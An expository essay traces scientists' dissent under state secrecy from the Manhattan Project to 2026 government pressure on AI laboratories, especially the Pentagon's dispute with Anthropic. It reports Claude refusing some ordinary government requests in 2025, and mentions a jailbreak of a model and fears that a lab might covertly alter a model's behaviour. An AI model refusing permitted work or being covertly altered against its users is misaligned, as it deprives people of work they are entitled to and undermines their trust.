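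Quitting was common among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, where turnover averaged 20 per cent a month and three workers resigned for every one the managers dismissed. They complained of illness, poor working conditions and bad housing. Scientists had more reason to stay. Young men at Los Alamos depended on the project for deferment from the draft, and Rotblat remembered colleagues who feared for their careers. The reason he heard most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others expected it to save American lives. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

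### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Other scientists stayed and tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan without warning. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory heard of this and formed a committee of seven under Franck, according to the museum's *The Franck Report* (2017).

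Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries on a desert or barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make American proposals for international control hard to trust. They also argued that secrecy would not protect the United States for long, since others might overcome its head start in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.) But a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, told the Interim Committee that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

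Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then drafted a petition to President Truman. In a cover letter of 4 July 1945, he reminded colleagues that people were condemning Germans for their silence under the Nazis. His first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures, and Szilard softened it to attract more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard and 69 co-signers, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms.

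The seventy signers all worked in Chicago. Gest signed a similar text at Oak Ridge. He later went through the archive file and, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted about 152 signatures on three petitions. The signers were about three in every 10,000 people who had worked on the project, but a much larger share of those who knew enough to sign. Military officers stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge.

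Szilard's petition never circulated at Los Alamos. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of collecting signatures there and that he was ashamed of having listened. But in his reply to Szilard at the time, Teller wrote that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls" (*Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, 1945). Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who suspects that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

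Szilard wanted to send the petition directly to the president, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He handed it over on 19 July. It went through two officials to Groves, who did not deliver it to Secretary of War Henry Stimson's office until 1 August. Stimson and Truman were still in Europe, according to Gest, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. A War Department memorandum later explained that the government had already settled the question and that scientists had been able to give their views through the panel. The panel's four scientists had advised the opposite of what the signers wanted.

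Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, also misused a poll of scientists in Chicago. Fifteen per cent wanted the bomb used in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Nichols added these together and later wrote that 61 per cent had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. He could as easily have added the 46 per cent to the 26 per cent who wanted a demonstration in the United States, and written that 72 per cent favoured some kind of demonstration first.

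Meanwhile Groves looked for grounds to act against Szilard. The letters in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* show that Groves asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, what he had heard from Szilard in 1943. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

Gest is probably right to doubt that the petition would have changed Truman's mind, since preparations were far advanced by July. Secrecy had a clearer effect on the public, who could not learn of the disagreement until the bombs had fallen. The army kept the petition secret until 1958. An officer told Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The Franck Report came out in 1946 with political passages missing. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) deciphered one sentence that the censors had inked over, in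 which the scientists feared that other nations would regard America as "a nascent Germany".

Few of the petition's signers kept working on weapons, according to the museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Many could not get clearances, and others no longer wanted to do it. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with its signers' job titles, found undated lists that rated each signer "Important" or "Not Important". He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against signers, which is plausible but unproven.

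### The campaign for civilian control

The same scientists did much better that autumn, once the public knew about the bomb and Congress had to pass a law about it. In October 1945 Truman endorsed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let military officers run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Representative Andrew May held a single day of hearings on the bill.

Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and elsewhere went to Washington to lobby against the bill. Some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation backed them. May agreed to a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon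 introduced another that put civilians in charge.

Scientists disagreed about the May–Johnson bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had considered it acceptable, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. Senator Arthur Vandenberg also helped defeat it by holding it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre. The scientists' new lobbying group, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, claims in *Our History* that it was instrumental in passing McMahon's bill. The group is hardly a neutral source, but the claim is reasonable. Groves had been able to delay a petition to the president, but he could not stop scientists from talking to senators and reporters about a bill.

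### What the Atomic Energy Act gave and took

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, and a civilian committee to advise them on science. It also created a military liaison committee that could take its objections to the president. The Act nationalized the making of nuclear explosives. The commission owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity, while universities and companies worked under contract.

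The scientists had wanted to discuss basic research freely again. Quist explains that McMahon's first draft would have left it uncontrolled, but Congress found it hard to separate basic science from technical secrets. Then news of Soviet spying broke in early 1946. The final Act defined nearly all information about atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power as "restricted data". The scientists had objected to ten-year prison terms in the May–Johnson bill, but the new law allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

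Restricted data is "born classified", which means it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, without any official deciding to classify it. This applies even to people who have never worked for the government, so a physicist working alone could, in principle, have no right to keep notes on their own discovery.

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 *The Progressive* refused a similar request, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication of its article. The government dropped the case after much the same information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions on publication were constitutional.

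The Act also required any university or company that wanted a contract to promise not to show restricted data to anyone until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had approved them. By the early 1950s the commission and the armed forces paid for most academic research in physics, so a physicist without a clearance lost access to many projects and jobs. The commission still faced political pressure despite being under civilian control. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* quotes a scientist who complained in 1948 that the commission was reluctant to offend conservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

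### The California oath

The University of California required a loyalty oath even from people who had no access to secrets. In 1949 its president, Robert Sproul, proposed that staff swear they were not Communists. The Free Speech Movement Archives' *The Loyalty Oath at the University of California* suggests that the aim was to prevent a state constitutional amendment that would have given the legislature power over the university in matters of loyalty.

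Many professors objected, but most eventually signed, as Italy's had in 1931. On 25 August 1950 the regents, who govern the university, dismissed 31 people who still refused, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *University of California Faculty Organize Opposition to Loyalty Oath*. The regents did not accuse them of being Communists. One was the historian Ernst Kantorowicz, who had left Nazi Germany and, after his dismissal, found a post at Princeton. Others resigned. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky signed but left for Stanford, where he later directed a major particle accelerator.

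The psychologist Edward Tolman led the refusers' lawsuit. On 17 October 1952, in *Tolman v. Underhill*, the California Supreme Court ruled that the university could not demand any loyalty oath except the one required of all state employees. The decision allowed the professors to return, but it rested on the state's authority over oaths and did not establish a right to refuse one. The state had meanwhile introduced its own anti-Communist oath, which the court upheld that year and did not strike down until 1967.

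One instructor, Fraser, had signed the regents' declaration but refused the state's oath, and the court denied him reinstatement (the opinion is available from FindLaw). The others won, but two years late, and some had already built careers elsewhere.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer's case shows how much a clearance depended on whether the government needed the person. In 1943 security officers did not want to clear him because of his left-wing associations. Groves knew about the associations but overruled the officers, according to a passage from his memoir in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*. In a 1946 letter published on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Groves told the new commission's chairman that he had cleared several people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty.

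By late 1953 the government could replace Oppenheimer as an adviser, and he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, and a three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. His lawyer had no clearance and could not see some of the evidence. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission then ruled against him by four to one, citing his character and associations. The dissenter on each panel was its only scientist.

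Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but the government no longer sought his advice. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested, without effect. Other advisers could see that unwelcome advice might later count against them, though nobody can measure how many kept quiet as a result. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been flawed.

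### The cryptographers

In the 1970s university researchers began publishing serious work on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had largely kept to itself. A 1951 law let the government put a secrecy order on a patent application, even if the inventor had used no government secrets or money. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for an encryption device, and he could have faced two years in prison for discussing it. A group of inventors in Seattle received another for a voice scrambler. Davida and the Seattle group went to the press, Davida's university protested, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

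The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an agreement with the researchers. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary review was unnecessary and would harm research. Some researchers took part and others ignored the scheme. The agency could ask authors to change or withhold a paper but could not require it.

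The US government classed encryption software as a munition, which let it control the software's export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and learned that he would need a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code, the human-readable text of a program, was speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeal court agreed in May 1999. The appeal court later withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. A judge dismissed the case in 2003.

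The courts and software companies, which had lobbied hard for permission to sell strong encryption abroad, both helped loosen the export rules. *Bernstein v. United States* made the old rules risky to defend. Unlike Szilard, who had needed the army's permission to publish his petition, Bernstein had written his program without a clearance or access to secrets, so he could explain the dispute to lawyers, reporters and other programmers while it was still going on.

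## How governments have pressed AI laboratories since 2025

Since 2025 the United States and China have tightened control over AI laboratories without taking ownership of them. American officials have used contracts, procurement law and export controls, most visibly against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Chinese measures that reporters have described mostly restrict where founders and researchers can travel.

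### Soft nationalization and its legal tools

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis wrote about the soft nationalization of AI laboratories. They thought the US government was unlikely to take over the laboratories outright and would more probably add controls one at a time as its national security concerns grew.

| Tool | What the government can do with it | What it cannot do with it |
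|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Refuse to buy unless the company accepts its terms | Make the company sign |
| Supply chain exclusion | Keep a supplier out of military systems, including through contractors | Make the supplier change its product |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | Clearly force it to make a product it does not sell |
| Export controls | Forbid foreigners' access to a technology, even inside the United States | Make the company supply the government |
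| Security clearances | Decide which companies and people may see secrets | Make anyone do secret work |

Only the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government order a company to supply something. It is unsettled whether officials could use it to demand an AI model without its usual restrictions, since the company could argue that such a model is a different product. The other tools work by refusal or prohibition, but they can still seriously harm a company if its private customers also become nervous.

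### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

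That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

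On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use.

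Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Its rival OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

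On 3 March, Hegseth formally issued two *supply chain risk designations* against Anthropic, under laws that Congress passed in 2010 and 2018. Such a designation is a government finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contractors. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

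### The government's reasons and the company's

The government's main argument was that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", as Hegseth put it. He said those decisions belonged to the president and the voters. A general who relies on a supplier's software has good reason to worry if the supplier restricts its use more than the law does.

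Michael set out the security case in a four-page memorandum, arguing that AI models are hard to inspect and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Government lawyers later put more weight on the risk that Anthropic could secretly train new versions of the model to follow its own moral judgments. They told the court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware.

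Michael also cited Anthropic's conduct. He said that in a December 2025 meeting, its leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer in combat could hardly wait for a company to answer the phone, though without the exception the contract would have forbidden the use. Michael also complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for publicity.

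The last complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record linked the operation to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

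Anthropic defended its two limits mainly by arguing that Claude was not ready. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. It objected on principle too, because it thought giving up these limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

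Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. But Claude had sometimes refused requests from government users. In 2025 it refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. The Pentagon could reasonably want to know in advance when Claude would refuse a request, whatever Anthropic's intentions were.

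### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because Congress had given the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority to review decisions under the 2018 law. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage the Pentagon's purchases during an active conflict.

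Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond the 2010 law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The law did not allow him to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

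Much of Lin's reasoning relied on dates. Michael wrote his memorandum on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon's own records contained no mention of a supply chain risk from Anthropic before then, although both limits had been in place for about two years. Lin also found it hard to reconcile a real fear of sabotage with Michael's friendly email of 4 March, or with the earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

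The threat is weaker evidence than the email. The Pentagon could have thought Claude essential and still worried about depending on a supplier it did not trust. The email is harder to explain, because it shows Michael was ready to sign a contract with a company he had just described as an unacceptable threat.

Lin said the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

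On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. That law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply skilful control, which requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

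The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well. To the company's point that it had no access to installed models, the majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that the president and the secretary, not judges, must balance such risks.

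Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had in mind hostile people who work by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for other suppliers.

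The warning seems justified. The government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. If honestly enforcing a contract can count as manipulation, the Pentagon could apply the label to many companies that train their own models and insist on their own terms of use.

The two courts disagreed most directly about motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and Michael supplied the main reasons for both. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court concluded that the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the government considered essential.

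The government's point was reasonable, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and ran into trouble only when it refused the term. But the refusal does not explain why Hegseth told contractors to end even their non-military business with the company. The appeals court did not have to address that order because it was reviewing a narrower exclusion.

As a result, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban on other agencies using Claude and Hegseth's wider boycott. Anthropic had estimated that the measures together would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. The government replied that Anthropic was still speaking freely and that its valuation had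 risen, but Lin attributed this to her March order, which had restored the situation before the measures.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when the article appeared on 20 November.

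### The export control order of June 2026

While these cases were going on, the government used a different tool. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone that night to make sure it complied.

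Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on its powers over exports. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter, and calls the order unprecedented.

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass the safeguards that stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

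Officials had grounds for caution. Anthropic had told them in April that an earlier Mythos model was powerful enough at cybersecurity to need special handling, and it admitted in June that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It called the order a misunderstanding and said the same standard would stop almost every new model from any company.

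The order lasted eighteen days, until the government lifted it on 30 June after negotiations. Anthropic had waited more than five months for Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon's measures, so such an order can do much of its damage before a court has considered the evidence.

The order affected the foreign employees much as losing a security clearance would have. They kept their jobs but could not use the models their company was building. Unlike a clearance decision, the order did not depend on anything the government believed about the individual. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they now need a way to check their users' nationality.

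### China's controls on AI staff

The Chinese government has gone further in restricting people's movements, though the evidence is weaker. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology publication, reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, had had to hand over their passports. The report relied on unnamed sources and does not establish whether the employer was mainly following officials' instructions or trying to avoid losing secrets and staff to competitors.

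The state's role is clearer in the case of Manus, a company that makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that the Chinese authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China while officials reviewed the sale. If this is right, moving the company abroad did not protect its founders once they were back in China. Kapitza lost his freedom to travel in much the same way, on a visit home.

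In May 2026 there were reports that AI staff at private Chinese firms needed official approval to travel abroad. China has long required this of many officials and employees of state companies. Extending it to private firms would matter more than the two earlier measures, because it would affect ordinary researchers who had done nothing to attract attention. These reports also depended on unnamed sources, so it is hard to say how many people the requirement covers or how often officials refuse.

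The American order of June stopped foreigners from using two models, but foreign employees could still resign and go elsewhere. A researcher who cannot leave China has fewer ways to pressure an employer or a ministry. However, a travel rule does not by itself determine what a laboratory builds.

### The argument over public ownership

If the government wants this much control, it could own the most capable AI itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued for a version of this, in which governments build AI models as a public alternative to those of the companies. They could do so without taking over an existing laboratory. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, opposes heavy state control over the industry.

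Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives is also one of the better arguments for public ownership. A company's managers answer to its owners and can change its limits on military use whenever they like. Elected officials could set the limits for a public laboratory, and voters could remove those officials. Supporters add that a public laboratory would not have to put profit first and could be more open about how its models work.

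Opponents of public ownership worry that it would slow progress and about how much power a government would gain. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's term and sue because it was a separate company. The head of a state laboratory who refused the same demand would probably lose the job, and the state would still have the models. Public ownership would therefore remove an obstacle to state capture, unless courts and legislators could restrain the government.

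The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gives some support to both sides, since it established public ownership under civilian control but also required loyalty investigations and secrecy. Schneier's proposal avoids most of these dangers because private laboratories would continue alongside the public one. But if the private laboratories still built the strongest models, the government would have the same reasons as before to pressure them.

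## What AI researchers have done under pressure

Staff at AI laboratories have twice forced their employers to reverse an important decision, at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2023. They were not opposing a state either time. In 2026, when the Pentagon demanded fewer limits on military AI, hundreds of employees at the same two companies protested and a few resigned, but both companies signed contracts.

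### Two revolts that succeeded

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. When Google employees learned in 2018 that the company was working on it, about 4,000 signed a petition and about a dozen resigned. The signers were roughly 5 per cent of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Fortune (2018) reported that technology workers had also started a petition aimed at Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

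Engineers could easily find other jobs in 2018, and Google could afford to give up Maven because it earned nearly all its money elsewhere. The Pentagon did not punish the company for leaving. It turned to other suppliers, including Amazon and Microsoft (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*), Palantir and, until recently, Anthropic (Transformer, *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*). The protest therefore changed Google's business more than what the Pentagon could buy.

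OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

The employees' threat to quit was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them, and OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff. The four directors who had dismissed Altman had no state's power to arrest people or cancel passports, and they could not find 700 replacements. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned deal would have let them sell their shares at a high price. Their revolt shows how powerful a nearly unanimous staff can be, but it is weak evidence that they would take the same risk for a principle that cost them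 money.

### The letters of February and March 2026

After the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight.

The number of signatures rose quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February. Two days later there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Nolan reported a total of nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* puts it at almost 1,000.

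The signers of 28 February were a small share of the workforce at both companies. They made up about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees and at least 0.9 per cent of OpenAI's staff of fewer than 10,000. The share among Alphabet's researchers was higher, because the company's total includes many people who do not work on AI.

The organisers understood the problem Granovetter modelled, in which people wait to see how many others will act. They wrote that the Pentagon's approach "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They checked that every signer was a current employee but let people hide their names from the public. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that when the letter had just over 450 signatures, about half the signers had given their names publicly. Hesitant researchers could therefore see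 how many colleagues had signed, and no one had to take the full risk of signing publicly.

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting it, signing as individuals. One was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whose support was harder to dismiss than a junior engineer's. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* quotes a New York Times report that the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because they remembered Maven and feared that the company might back out again.

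OpenAI had already made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over it. She objected to spying on Americans without a judge's approval and to weapons that kill without a person's permission, and said limits on both had "deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman later called his conduct "opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of the deal. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so his change of tone cannot be attributed to staff pressure alone.

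### Google's classified contract

In April more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. More than 18 were senior staff, some of them vice-presidents, according to Quartz (2026). The signers argued that harmful uses of classified systems could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its existing military contracts and to set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

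On 27 April, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful governmental purpose". The Next Web reports that these networks are not connected to the public internet and that the armed forces use them to plan missions, analyse intelligence and target weapons.

The contract states that, without appropriate human oversight and control, the models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. But Google accepted that it has no right to control or veto lawful government operations, and it agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

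Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no obligation Google could enforce, whereas "shall not" would have. He told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee at least some protection against domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and the rest may weaken that guarantee.

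Many employees learned of the deal from news stories colleagues shared in group chats. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly said Google would not give in and had urged staff to trust them. The nearest thing to an announcement was a paragraph in a company newsletter in which Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI without mentioning a contract. By early May the letter to Pichai had about a thousand signatures, but Google did not change its position.

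Google dropped out of a Pentagon contest to build autonomous drone swarms on the morning it signed the Pentagon's general contract for Gemini, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Turner attributes the withdrawal to an internal ethics review. Such a review can stop a project that is obviously a weapon, but it is much less useful for a general contract, because Google will not know what the Pentagon is doing with Gemini.

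### Why the staff had less influence than in 2018

A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since made it harder for staff to organise. The company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024 it fired more than two dozen people who protested against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply Israel's government with cloud computing and AI. In February 2025 it removed the promise not to build AI for weapons from its principles, so staff could no longer hold their leaders to that promise.

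Employees also worried more about their jobs. Technology companies were laying people off and hoped that AI would replace some engineers. In July 2026, 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026), more than four times as many as had signed the letter on military work. A DeepMind researcher said some people had not heard of the military letter because nobody discussed the contract on official channels.

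The government's position had also changed. Google had risked losing one contract in 2018, but when it signed in 2026 it had just watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Refusing would therefore have been expensive for Google, and the armed forces would still have had AI because OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms. Nobody has published evidence that Google's leaders signed out of fear, and they told staff that they worked with the military "proudly".

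### Employees and executives who support military work

Some people in AI serve the armed forces willingly. In June 2025 four technology executives joined the US Army Reserve as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise the Army on technology. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research.

Supporters make a democratic argument that is hard to dismiss. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power. A few hundred engineers are unelected, and they may be wrong about which weapons a country needs. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, argued that Google has to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. Many Manhattan Project scientists reasoned similarly.

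Turner replies that a company can help a democracy defend itself and still refuse particular uses. He wrote a 25-page proposal that would have allowed missile defence but not autonomous targeting without human control. He admits that the Pentagon would probably have rejected it, but he thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have been in a much stronger position if they had refused together.

Nobody has measured how many laboratory employees agree with either side. An organiser of the April letter claimed "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind", but the evidence for this is thin. About 200 people, roughly 5 per cent of DeepMind, signed a similar letter in 2024, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. If DeepMind was still about the same size in 2026 and all thousand signers of the letter to Pichai worked there,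 they made up a quarter of its staff. The rest may have approved of the contract, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

### Resignations and departures

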